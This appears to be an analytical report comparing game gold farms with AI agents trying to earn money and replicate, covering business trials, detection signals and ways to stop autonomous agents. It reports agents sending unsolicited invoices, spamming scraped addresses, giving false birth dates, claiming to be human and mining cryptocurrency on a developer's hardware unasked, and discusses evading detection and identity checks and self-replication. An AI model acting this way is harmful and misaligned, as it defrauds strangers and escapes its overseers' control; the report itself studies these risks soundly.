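Jagex has repeatedly said that it makes very few mistakes. In its early-2024 post, it reported overturning about 0.36% of all bans on appeal, but only 38 incorrect bans so far that year. At 67,000 bans a week, 0.36% would be about 240 every week. Both figures can be right if most of the other bans it lifted were on accounts that hijackers had been using. In 2025, Jagex named hijacking as the most common reason for lifting a ban.

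Jagex's 2025 roundup put the "false positive ban rate" below 1% but didn't say what the rate was a share of. If it was a share of the year's 4.29 million Old School bans, up to 42,900 of them could have been mistakes. If it was a share of the 89,000 appeals that Jagex had processed since September, there were fewer than 890 mistakes in that period. In either case, the rate can include only the mistakes that Jagex discovered.

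A low error figure also doesn't show how likely innocent players are to lose their accounts, because it measures the share of bans that were wrong, not the share of innocent players who were banned. Suppose an operator bans a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to innocent people, so 1% of its bans are wrong. If farms then open twice as many accounts and the operator catches those too, the error figure falls to about 0.5%, even though the same 10,000 innocent people lose their accounts.

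Jagex said in spring 2025 that a second employee checked every ban. At one minute per account, checking all 4.29 million Old School bans would have taken 71,500 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 40 people. Presumably staff checked similar accounts in groups, which is reasonable for a farm but might also get an ordinary player banned if their account looked like the farm's.

Players aren't reliable judges either. About half of the accounts they report for botting aren't bots, according to Jagex's *I reported one or more players for cheating* (2025). People playing on phones often repeat simple tasks without talking to anyone, so other players mistake them for bots. In Jagex's December 2024 survey, 77% of those who had appealed a ban or mute were unhappy with the experience. Many of them had probably broken the rules, but Jagex responded by allowing second appeals and having a person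 review each one.

### Accounts, sellers or the game itself?

Each kind of enforcement affects a different part of a farm's finances, so a farm needs a different answer to each.

| Target | Effect on the farm | How the farm can respond | Cost to other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot accounts | Shorter account lifetimes | Buy more accounts or change the bot | Mistaken bans |
| Sellers and bankers | Loss of stored gold | Spread the gold over more characters | Bans for gifts that look like sales |
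| Buyers | Fewer customers | Disguise deliveries or cut prices | Little, unless the operator misjudges a gift |
| Bot makers | Loss of the software | Switch to another bot | None directly |
| Official currency sales | A lower price for gold | Undercut the official price | Richer players can buy an advantage |
| Rules of the game | Harder gathering or delivery | Find another activity or route | Everyone has to live with the new rules |

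Closing the accounts that store or sell gold can cost a farm far more than closing the ones that gather it, because the owner loses gold they have already paid to produce. In one wave of bans in EVE Online, connected with gambling websites, CCP probably froze about 25.8 trillion ISK, the game's currency. Massively OP estimated its value at $303,000 to $405,000, based on how much official game time it would buy.

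Changing the game's rules can do still more, as the trade restriction of 2008 did, but operators have to weigh every change against the harm to ordinary players. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) proposed making players complete certain quests before they could use the traps, shields and shops that bots relied on. It also proposed making the monks who guard the Wine of Zamorak, an item popular with bots, attack anyone who stole it by magic. These changes would have made a bot's first hours less profitable, but honest newcomers would have had to meet the same requirements.

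In 2023 Jagex delayed teleports out of the Revenant Caves, a dangerous area popular with bots, and ordinary players objected strongly. The company later concluded that it should keep improving parts of the game that players enjoyed, even if farms profited from them too.

Jagex was willing to go further with the Duel Arena, where players bet gold on fights. The arena accounted for 38% of real-world trading bans in 2021, or thousands of bans a month. Jagex announced a limit of 50 million gold on each duel in the main RuneScape game and planned to replace the arena in early 2022. Unlike the ban on unbalanced trades, this closed one busy route for moving gold without restricting ordinary trade.

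## What have AI agents earned so far, in game worlds and in real businesses?

AI agents have earned very little money without a lot of human help. In three live trials between July and December 2026, agents ran 23 businesses that took in $826 altogether, and none made a profit. The best counterexample is a group of office vending machines that agents ran at a profit after a bad start, but people had chosen the business, put the machines in front of customers and helped to restock them.

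Agents have done better in games and simulations, where nobody has to be persuaded to buy anything.

### Playing RuneScape without an opponent

loopwork's *RS-SDK* is the free kit behind RuneBench, the benchmark in which agents play RuneScape by writing scripts. Its server imitates the game as it was in 2004. The kit passes each command in a script, such as an order to walk to a certain spot, to a modified copy of the program that players use. That program carries out the command and sends back the new state of the game. Users can run a private server or connect to a public one for bots only, which ranks them by how high a level they reach in how little playing time.

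*RuneBench* has 32 tasks, with a 15-minute and a 30-minute version for each of 16 skills, such as mining, cooking and thieving. Max Bittker, who built the benchmark, first scored agents by the total experience their characters gained, but the winners mostly repeated one basic activity and hardly ever stopped. He now scores them by their fastest rate of gain in any 15-second window, which rewards looking for better methods. The winning runs under this rule used many locations and changed methods as the character's level rose. According to *RuneBench*, small samples and the game's complexity make comparisons between models imprecise.

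A peak rate is a poor guide to income. A script that works well for 15 seconds and then gets stuck scores as high as one that keeps up the same pace for a week, but the first would be useless to a gold farm.

An earlier version of the tests came closer to gold farming. Bittker's *rs-bench* included three tasks in which the agent had to collect as many coins as it could in 15 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours. The server ran at eight times the normal speed, so two hours of real time equaled 16 hours of ordinary play. The extra speed also makes agents look cheaper to run than they would be in a live game. An agent that consulted its model every minute would need eight times as much inference to collect the same gold at normal speed.

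The server leaves out most of what makes gold farming difficult. The developers switched off the random events that the original game used to interrupt bots. Characters never get tired from running, and they gain levels faster. New characters are free, and no operator is looking for the ones that belong to a farm. Nobody outside the game buys the coins, so the agent doesn't have to advertise them, deliver them or collect payment. Chat is off by default to protect agents from scams and from messages meant to give them new instructions. The scripts don't work on Jagex's servers.

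A person also did some of the repair work. Bittker ran a batch of agents, sorted their failures and added the missing features to the kit. A bot farm's programmer does much the same when a game update breaks the bot. The tests are good evidence that a model can write a game script once someone has built reliable controls for it, but they don't show how long its accounts would survive in a real game or whether it could sell the gold.

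### Three trials with real money

Bottleneck Labs ran the first two trials. In July 2026, it put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a simple iPhone app that was already on sale (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*). In the second trial, published in September 2026 as *7 AI models ran real businesses*, it had seven models start businesses from scratch.

The third and largest trial was Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which came out on 5 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five businesses and ran them. Andon Labs lists the sales and losses of all fifteen, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and the revenue.

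| Trial | What people supplied | Length | Revenue | Loss before inference | Inference bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | An app with 61 users, $350, a computer, a bank account, email | 24 hours | $0 | $99.50 | Perhaps $350 |
| Seven models, one business each | $300 each, a computer, a bank account, card payments, email | 72 hours | $0 | About $360 in total | About $2,800 in total |
| MMM-Bench, 15 businesses | $1,000 each, a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, email | 77 hours | $826 in total | $2,742 in total | Unknown |

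Sol's inference bill is a guess. Its balance fell by $99.50, but the article's title puts the loss at $447. If the other $347.50 was inference, it cost about $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) that Sol read. Inference for the seven models cost roughly $10 per million, so either Sol's was unusually cheap or the $447 is not simply the fall in its balance plus inference.

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents very short instructions, telling Sol to grow the business as much as possible and the seven models to make as much money as they could. Andon Labs set stricter rules. Its agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell only things a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

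### Finding customers

Most of the agents could build something to sell, but few could get anyone to look at it. Sol gained five users for the app. It quickly found parts of the app to improve, then decided its time would be better spent on finding users. Bot checks kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It got permission from the founder of a patient support group to promote the app on the group's forum. When another bot check blocked the post, the founder agreed to post the message at Sol's request. In the last 12 hours, Sol changed the price six times and ended up giving the app away.

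Bottleneck Labs caused some of these problems itself, so the trial was partly a test of the equipment. One of the payment cards it had given Sol didn't work because the bank's card-issuing system was broken. The web browser also used up the computer's memory, which stopped all work for three hours, and Sol never identified the cause.

The seven agents in the later trial bought advertisements that appeared only 76 times, and their businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total. Even if one visitor in 25 normally buys something, 11 visitors will more likely than not buy nothing. Nearly all the agents also chose to sleep most of the time, waiting for something to happen. One, running on a model called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

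The agents in MMM-Bench had more money and could buy Google ads, which produced all 12 of their sales. Claude made 11 sales totaling $698, Gemini made one for $128, and Astra made none.

Claude's advertising cost more than it brought in. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 (their revenue plus their losses), or $2.45 for every dollar they took in. The business with the most revenue, which offered same-day printing of funeral programmes, also had the largest loss, selling two orders for $338 and losing $503.

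Rescheck Desk came closer to breaking even. It prepared reports builders need to show that a house meets energy rules, sold four for a total of $316, and lost $134. At the same price, two more sales would have covered its spending if each report cost almost nothing to produce.

Claude turned 1.7% of the clicks on its advertisements into sales. According to Faisal, businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. If Claude had matched that rate at the same average price, its revenue would have been about $1,640, nearly enough to cover what it spent. This somewhat supports Andon Labs' view that the best models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own. But Claude made only 11 sales, so a few more or fewer could change the figures a lot, and the calculation leaves out the cost of inference.

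Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and ranked first in Andon Labs' comparison. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs thought this came more from pessimism than from data, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). All fifteen businesses lost money, so Astra's pessimism was right, at least for those 77 hours. But an agent that had to pay for its own inference couldn't earn the money for it by doing nothing.

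### Spam, false invoices and offers of work

Several of Bottleneck Labs' agents emailed strangers offering paid services. Sol, which also took part in the seven-model trial, offered to repair people's web pages within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages and got no replies.

Grok 4.5 tried the same approach on a much larger scale. It offered to rewrite job seekers' CVs and collected about 780 of their email addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total and made no sales, and the only money that came in was $5 that Grok paid itself.

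Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, started a service that checked publicly available computer code for problems, and sent some programmers a free report. When its email provider limited the number of messages it could send, it paid for another provider and sent 113 more before that one blocked it. It then began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices to customers on the sender's behalf. Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to follow up on the free reports.

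One agent sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything. Another agent, Grok, billed people for $81 in the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and cancelled the invoices.

Nobody knows how many people would have paid. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, so two average payments would have covered the $400 of inference that an agent in that trial used on average. Some businesses pay invoices without checking them, which is why false invoices are a common fraud. But the victims could have disputed the payments, and Stripe could have frozen the account before Qwen spent the money. The experiment shows that an agent may try this kind of fraud without being told to, but not whether the fraud works.

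Sol tried to buy success in its own trial by paying $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, under an offer that also gave them a reason to pay for it. If they had paid, Sol's revenue would have come out of its own budget.

### What the agents cost to run

The seven-model trial provides the clearest figures on inference costs. Running seven agents for 72 hours cost about $2,800, or $5.56 per agent per hour. The true rate was somewhat higher because two agents didn't finish the trial, and higher still for the hours when the agents were active. A bot farm pays roughly 5 to 12 cents an hour to run an account, so each agent cost as much to run as 50 or more game bots.

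Bottleneck Labs paid for the inference separately. If the agents had paid for it from their own accounts, the average agent would have spent about $133 a day on inference and $17 a day on everything else. It would have used up its $300 and shut down after two days, a day before the trial ended.

MMM-Bench's fifteen businesses took in an average of 72 cents for each hour they ran. Claude's took in $1.81 an hour, less than a third of the $5.56 an hour that inference cost in Bottleneck Labs' trial. At that rate, inference for all fifteen would have cost about $6,400, more than twice what they lost on everything else. The models and tasks were different, so the actual cost could have been much lower or higher. But even with no other expenses, inference would have had to cost no more than 72 cents an hour for the businesses to break even as a group.

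The same problem affects agents that trade cryptocurrency. Blockport's *LLM ‘inference tax’ erodes retail Solana bot gains* cites examples from the company Agent37 in which a trading bot made about $2 a day and spent about $10 a day on calls to a leading model. The bot has no trouble finding buyers, because its market is always open, but it loses about $8 a day. Agent37 recommends smaller, cheaper models for simple decisions. If a model at a tenth of the price made equally good trades, the bot would clear about $1 a day. Agent37 gives advice on cheaper models, so it has a reason to pick examples like these, and they don't show what a typical trading bot earns.

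Inference may get cheaper, and an agent can also use less of it. A gold farm can run a finished script without the model that wrote it. Similarly, an agent with an online shop could build a website that takes orders automatically, then run only when a customer has a question. The sleeping agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial cost little to run because they used little inference, but they went to sleep before they had any customers.

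### Small sales by agents that sell their own story

Some people have let an agent run a business for longer than a few days and published a diary of its progress. In March 2026 one such agent, Grove, reported its first sale in The $200/Month CEO's *An AI Agent Made Its First Dollar* (2026), a newsletter issue that it wrote itself. After 27 days, a stranger in Germany had paid $19 for a set of files from the system that Grove used to run its businesses. If the newsletter's name refers to its monthly budget, the project had cost about $180 by then, more than nine times what it had earned.

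Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes Tally, an agent with the harder target of making $10,000 honestly in 60 days, starting with $100. Its product is a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. At the end of its second day, Tally had spent nothing, sold nothing and attracted 24 visitors. It had also found another agent selling similar guides, whose website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

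These are the agents' own reports, so they are weak evidence, although results invented to impress people would presumably be higher than zero. Grove and Tally also sell an unusual product, the story of an AI that runs a business, which people may buy out of curiosity. That could support a few famous agents, but it would work poorly for thousands of copies, since each new copy would make the story less interesting.

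### Vending machines that made a profit

The strongest evidence that agents can make money comes from vending machines. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office and let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run it. Anthropic chose a shop because a simple business would be a good first test of whether an AI could manage and acquire economic resources.

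Claudius lost money at first. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into selling goods far below cost, especially tungsten cubes. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, the companies gave Claudius a newer model and software to keep track of customers. They also installed a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a loss became rare as this phase went on. The companies added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but The Decoder calls the results of the new hierarchy mixed. Because the companies kept changing the system, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from the other changes people made.

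Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the machine much better. Petersson also said that agents were now running businesses that hired staff and managed supply chains. Andon Labs earns its money from such agents, so this opinion is not neutral, but it fits Anthropic's results.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers for seven machines, but could ask Andon Labs for help with orders and physical work such as restocking. Andon Labs charged the agents a fee for this, which is a sensible way to include human help in a business's costs. The early machines therefore can't have literally matched Fortune's description of the original idea, an agent that runs a business with no human input.

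The machines also had a big advantage over the businesses in MMM-Bench. They stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where customers walked past every day and could ask for new products on Slack, the chat service they already used at work. Claudius didn't have to think of a business that people would want, pay for advertisements, or persuade strangers to trust an unknown website.

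Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, though it made nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' real-world trials. The contrast suggests that Sol is much better at managing a business that already has customers than at finding them. The shorter time could also explain part of the difference, since the real-world trials gave Sol at most three days.

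Astra's balance comes to about $42 a day, about a third of the $133 daily inference bill in the seven-model trial. A vending machine needs much less attention than a new business, so an agent could probably run one for far less than that. It would still have to spend less on inference than the machine made in profit.

### The Alibaba mining report

An agent in training at Alibaba reportedly began mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. Mining means running computer calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins. The agent seems to have been ROME, the subject of *Let It Flow* (2025). ROME's developers trained it through trial and error on many tasks at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

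Mining cryptocurrency is an obvious way for an agent to get money because it requires neither customers nor a bank account, but somebody has to pay for the computers. An agent in training uses its developer's processors and electricity, so mining on them is closer to theft than to business. An agent that rented the same machines would make money only if the coins were worth more than the rent, and competition among miners tends to prevent that. The episode is therefore more relevant to whether an agent might try to get money on its own initiative than to whether it could support itself.

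### Who supplied the accounts, money and publicity?

People opened the bank and payment accounts in all the live trials of new businesses. According to Tally's website, its owner had to do the banking tasks that an AI legally can't. MMM-Bench supposedly allowed no human help once the businesses had started, but Astra asked for it 21 times, partly because it refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Gemini itself did some of the tasks that the other models passed to a person, twice by entering a made-up date of birth.

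None of the agents found its own starting money either. The businesses in MMM-Bench used about $3,570 of their $15,000, including what they earned, and the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial spent only 17% of theirs, so more capital probably wouldn't have helped much, except to pay for inference.

Customers were the scarce resource. MMM-Bench's agents paid Google for theirs and lost money doing so, Grove and Tally relied on people's curiosity, and Claudius had an office full of customers. A gold farm can find a buyer more easily because it can sell to a broker. An agent might earn a steadier income by producing something that already has a market price than by inventing a new business, although competition could push that price down, as it did with gold.

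### How much do the failures prove?

Three days is a short time for a new business. Grove needed 27 days to sell anything, and Claudius lost money before it became profitable, so a 72-hour trial would have recorded both as failures. MMM-Bench also started on 30 November, so the results might differ outside the Christmas season. But the agents used their time poorly, and an agent that sleeps for 40 of its first 72 hours won't necessarily do better with another month.

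MMM-Bench's agents might have sold more without the rule against cold outreach, since many honest businesses find their first customers by writing to strangers. The 2,797 emails in Bottleneck Labs' trial suggest they wouldn't have sold much more, at least if they had written as carelessly as Grok. A well-chosen message to 50 people who needed the product might have worked better, but neither trial tested that properly.

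Some of the agents also gave up income to stay within the rules. Claude refused to enter a false date of birth because it would be "a false statement about identity". A model that was willing to lie could finish more sign-up forms, and it could take money from people without delivering anything. Dishonesty doesn't always make money, though. Gemini was willing to give false birth dates and to promise customers things it didn't yet have, and it lost more than the others, $256 per business. But Gemini was trying to run a real shop, so we can't tell from its results how much an agent would make from stolen card numbers, false invoices or blackmail.

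Nobody in these trials tried to measure income from crime, because the victims would have been real. Bottleneck Labs came closest, by accident, and rightly stopped the agents before anyone could pay. The agents' failure to earn an honest living in three days is therefore fairly good evidence that agents of late 2026 could not quickly support themselves by starting small online businesses. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that is willing to steal, or that has several months and somebody else's computers.

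## Which of these barriers and signals would an AI agent meet outside games?

An AI agent outside games could probably disguise its behaviour better than a game bot can, but it would depend more on suppliers. It needs a model, a computer and somewhere to keep money, and the companies that provide these can often cut it off. There is no documented case of an agent supporting itself while somebody tried to stop it, so this comparison relies on evidence from related cases, such as shopping agents and networks of fake accounts.

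### What an agent can do that a game bot can't

When a game update breaks a bot, a person has to repair it. An agent can read the error message, rewrite its script and try again, but this doesn't always work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never found the cause of its browser trouble.

An agent can also change its line of business. A farm's script is useless outside its game, but an agent that loses access to one marketplace can try another. Qwen similarly switched from emails to invoices, though neither earned it anything.

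Another advantage is that an agent can hold a conversation, so it can answer a moderator's questions and deal with customers. It could hire someone for jobs that need a body. Axios' *The bot population bomb* mentions Rentahuman, a marketplace where people sell their time to AI agents.

Perhaps an AI agent's biggest advantage outside games is that no company sees as much as a game operator does. NCSOFT, for example, could compare each character's movements, trades and internet address. By contrast, a marketplace sees what an agent sells, a payment firm sees its money, a cloud provider sees its computer, and a model provider sees the text it sends and receives. These companies would have to share customer information to get a similar view, and they may be in different countries.

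### What an agent depends on

An agent costs far more to run than a script, so it needs much better-paid work than gold farming just to break even.

An AI agent with no owner also has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account or sign a contract as a bot farm's owner can. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concludes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. An agent with no owner is in a weaker legal position because it has nobody to delegate that authority in the first place.

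Finally, a model provider may be able to shut an AI agent off. When Jagex bans a bot, the script still works on the farm's next account, but if a model provider closes an agent's account, the agent stops working unless it has another provider ready.

*Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that helps a language model carry out long tasks. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one of these agents from another, and an agent could copy that text to a new server in about a second. Because the model stays with its provider, these agents could spread much more easily than agents that had to copy a model, but every copy would need access to a provider's model.

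An agent could avoid model providers by running an openly available model on rented machines, but it would then need a lot more hardware and have a much bigger bill from a cloud provider. The essay estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte. It would take 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model.

A smaller model would need fewer processors but might also earn less. When the essay appeared, its author thought that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, and expected open models to follow. Open models have since improved, so this is now less of an obstacle.

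### Which signals carry over?

The table lists the main signals from games, who could see them elsewhere, and whether anyone has measured them there.

| Signal | Who could see it outside games | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timing and unnatural movement | Websites and marketplaces | Measured for seven browsing agents |
| Many accounts doing similar work | Marketplaces and model providers | Measured by a model provider |
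| Shared payment details and internet addresses | Payment firms, cloud providers and model providers | Measured by a model provider |
| Money converging on a few wallets | Payment firms, or anyone if the payments are on a public blockchain | Measured, but honest businesses can look the same |
| Steady spending on computing | Cloud providers, model providers and payment firms | Inferred |

All the measurements come from agents or account networks that people controlled. They show what a company can detect, but not how often it would catch an agent that had no owner.

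### Timing and movement on the web

So far, AI agents have been recognizable by the way their software moves the mouse and enters text, even though a language model varies what it does more than a script does. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with 56 students on a purpose-built website, where they booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 attempts. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked on instead of moving across the screen as the students' did. Most agents pasted their text or typed it with only a few milliseconds between keys.

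A classifier that used 50 measures of this behaviour identified the visitors almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.999 out of 1. On a task it had not seen in training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

The classifier may have been better at telling agents from people than the lower scores suggest, because mistaking one agent for another also counted as an error. However, the students used their own computers, so the browser details may partly have helped the classifier recognise the researchers' test machines rather than the agents themselves.

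The signals came from the agents' tools. Skyvern's code, for example, enters most of a long text at once and types the last 20 characters 10 milliseconds apart. Everyone who uses the same version leaves the same traces, much as every account in a bot farm may run the same script. None of the seven agents seemed to be trying to hide, but a tool's developer could change these traces, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

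Varied behaviour also costs money because it requires inference. If an agent saves on inference by writing a script and running that instead, its behaviour becomes repetitive again. Agents with the most profitable work can therefore best afford to look human.

Every bot in RuneScape breaks the rules, but an agent on a shopping site may be buying clothes for its owner. Even a perfect detector of agents would therefore not show which ones the site should stop. If one in 1,000 agents on the site had no owner, the detector would flag 999 legitimate agents for each one that its operator wanted to stop.

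### Linked accounts at a model provider

The closest measured parallel to a bot farm is a network of fake customer accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for training their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have stood out.

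The accounts were easier to detect as a group than individually. In DeepSeek's case, they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three companies using IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

The companies got access through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place, just as in a bot farm. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

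This is good evidence that payment details and coordinated timing remain useful signals outside games. It is weaker evidence about how many such networks escape detection, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it found. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which gave it a reason to stress the scale of the problem. A single agent with one account would produce this pattern only if it made copies that shared payment details or behaved alike.

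### Following the money

In games, gold that flows from many accounts to one banker looks suspicious. Payments between AI agents are harder to judge. The best data concern x402, a system that lets an agent pay for online services with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. The agent asks for a service, receives a price and signs a payment. An intermediary called a facilitator then sends the payment to the blockchain and pays the fee.

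In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total and averaging about 32 cents each. The researchers found that most of the usual signs of fake trade don't work here, because honest customers are also bots, they pay the same small amount repeatedly, and a legitimate company may fund thousands of its customers' agents from one account.

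The main test was whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. By this test, 21% of the payments were fictitious, because they went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets and could be fakes or a company's internal bookkeeping.

The test would probably miss a self-supporting agent, because such an agent takes money from strangers and pays it to a cloud provider. An investigator might detect it from a few wallets whose income keeps going to computing. But plenty of small software businesses spend their income the same way, and nobody has tested whether an investigator could distinguish them from an agent.

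Agents also seem unable to earn much yet by selling to other agents on Base. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. That is about $671 a day, enough to pay the inference bills of about five agents like those in Bottleneck Labs' trial, at $133 each per day. If every payment that wasn't provably fake is counted, the total would be at most $20.3 million, enough for about 540 agents.

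Spending on computing is the hardest signal for an agent to avoid, since an agent can't run without a computer, but the signal can still be hard to recognise. *Personality self-replicators* recommends that hosting companies look for servers that frequently call model providers and watch those servers for dangerous behaviour. An ordinary customer service chatbot also makes frequent calls, so a host would need other evidence before shutting a server down.

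### Identity and payment systems for agents

Banks and shops designed their checks for people. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, quotes an executive at the payments company FinteqHub who says that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks like fraud even if an agent is only doing what its owner asked. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* quotes an International Monetary Fund paper that similarly warns that fraud models based on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the transactions.

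Payment companies are therefore developing "know your agent" checks, meant to establish which agent is paying, who owns it and what the owner has authorised. In a live pilot that Daly describes, the invoicing company Billtrust uses a Visa system to authenticate a customer's agent before another firm, BILL, completes the payment. J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit has tested a stricter arrangement with Hyundai Card. When Hyundai Card's agent requests a currency exchange, J.P. Morgan's system compares the request with a digitally signed mandate, then makes the trade, refuses it or passes it to a person.

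The IMF paper *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) recommends this kind of separation. An agent can interpret its owner's wishes and plan a purchase in unpredictable ways, but fixed rules should decide whether the payment goes through.

These systems were still at an early stage in late 2026. In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began working on a way for different networks to recognise the same trusted agents (Gordon, *‘Know your agent’*, 2026). Hong Kong had started testing identity checks for agents a few weeks earlier (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) described a field divided among several identity frameworks. FinteqHub's executive expects that, until such checks are widespread, agents will make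 payments only in cases that a person has approved in advance.

These systems make payments easier for an agent with a cooperative owner. They also make the agent easier to trace, because they link its payments to the person or company that authorised them. A payment firm could then stop a misbehaving agent by cancelling its mandate, without closing the owner's account.

An agent without an owner gains much less, because it can't truthfully identify an owner when checked. It would need a false or borrowed identity, and RepliBench includes a task on getting past identity checks for this reason. A careless owner is a more ordinary problem. Even if nobody watches an agent, its mandate remains valid, and payments within its limits will keep passing the checks.

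Cryptocurrency leaves another gap, because the blockchain doesn't show who controls an x402 payment. But most of these payments pass through a few facilitators. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that Coinbase, by far the largest, handled 77 million transactions worth $26.9 million between October and late December 2025. Coinbase could refuse to serve a suspicious wallet, though the agent might find another facilitator or a seller who accepts direct transfers.

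The new checks could also change how websites treat agents that don't identify themselves. If most honest agents carry credentials, unidentified agents will stand out. But if shops relax their fraud rules to avoid losing customers, unidentified agents will benefit too. In the browsing study, at least four of the seven agents did not use a voluntary system for signing their web requests. Cloudflare's free blocking tools fully stopped only one agent, probably because it had identified itself.

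### Where could somebody stop a self-supporting agent?

Writers on autonomous replication disagree about how hard it would be to stop agents that have begun to support themselves. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post from May 2024, calls openly available models a severe threat and argues for adopting a nonproliferation treaty before AI systems can replicate.

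Sceptics accept that criminal income is hard to stop, but think it would be easier to prevent an agent from spending it on computing. They also expect agents to become easier to find as they do more work. Others reply that powerful processors are already scattered around the world, that some sellers hardly check their customers, and that an operation split into independent groups could survive the loss of several groups.

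*Personality self-replicators* considers four ways to shut agents down: through their hosts, model providers, funding, or security flaws in their software. Each could work in some cases, but an agent might move to a host that is harder to reach, switch to an open model, or use a new cryptocurrency, and developers fix security flaws. The essay therefore estimates that shutting agents down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult.

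*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, is more pessimistic. In it, people release agents that run on an open model in mid-2026, and by November about 100,000 are running, most of them to earn money. Identity checks at cloud providers later slow the agents but don't stop them. The date now looks too early, because the agents in the live trials of late 2026 couldn't cover their costs.

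The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. The sceptics want to keep such agents few and poor, while their opponents doubt that anyone could remove them all. Gold farming suggests that both could be right, since game operators have sometimes removed most of the bots for months, but no campaign has removed them all.

The sceptics can point to RuneScape's 2008 trade restriction, which seems to have reduced botting by making gold harder to deliver. Access to computing might be a similar bottleneck for agents. But honest players disliked the restriction, and strict checks on everyone who rents a server could become unpopular too.

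Some evidence suggests that size attracts attention. In the Lineage study, bans were far more common in large star-shaped trading networks than in small ones. The networks also differed in other ways, so size may not fully explain the difference.

On the other side, banned operations can return quickly. RuneScape's bots returned to their old numbers within a year of the 2011 update. *Personality self-replicators* mentions a similar case outside games, the malicious program Emotet. Authorities in eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

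A crackdown that removes only some agents can also leave behind the ones that are hardest to stop. The 2011 update, for example, did not stop bots that read the screen. AI agents that survived a crackdown could make copies of themselves that share whatever let them survive.

However, these farms recovered with help from their owners, who could write new software, spend their savings or wait for enforcement to weaken. An agent that lost its model, server and money on the same day would have nobody to restart it, unless a copy survived elsewhere or a person wanted it back. Agents without owners would therefore probably recover less well than bot farms did.

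Gold farming doesn't show whether blocking purchases of computing would work, because nobody tried to stop farms from buying computers. The closest evidence suggests it might not, since companies that weren't allowed to buy access to Anthropic's Claude still got it on a large scale through resellers. But those companies had staff and plenty of money, and Anthropic eventually identified them. A small agent that could barely pay its bills might not be able to afford a reseller's markup.

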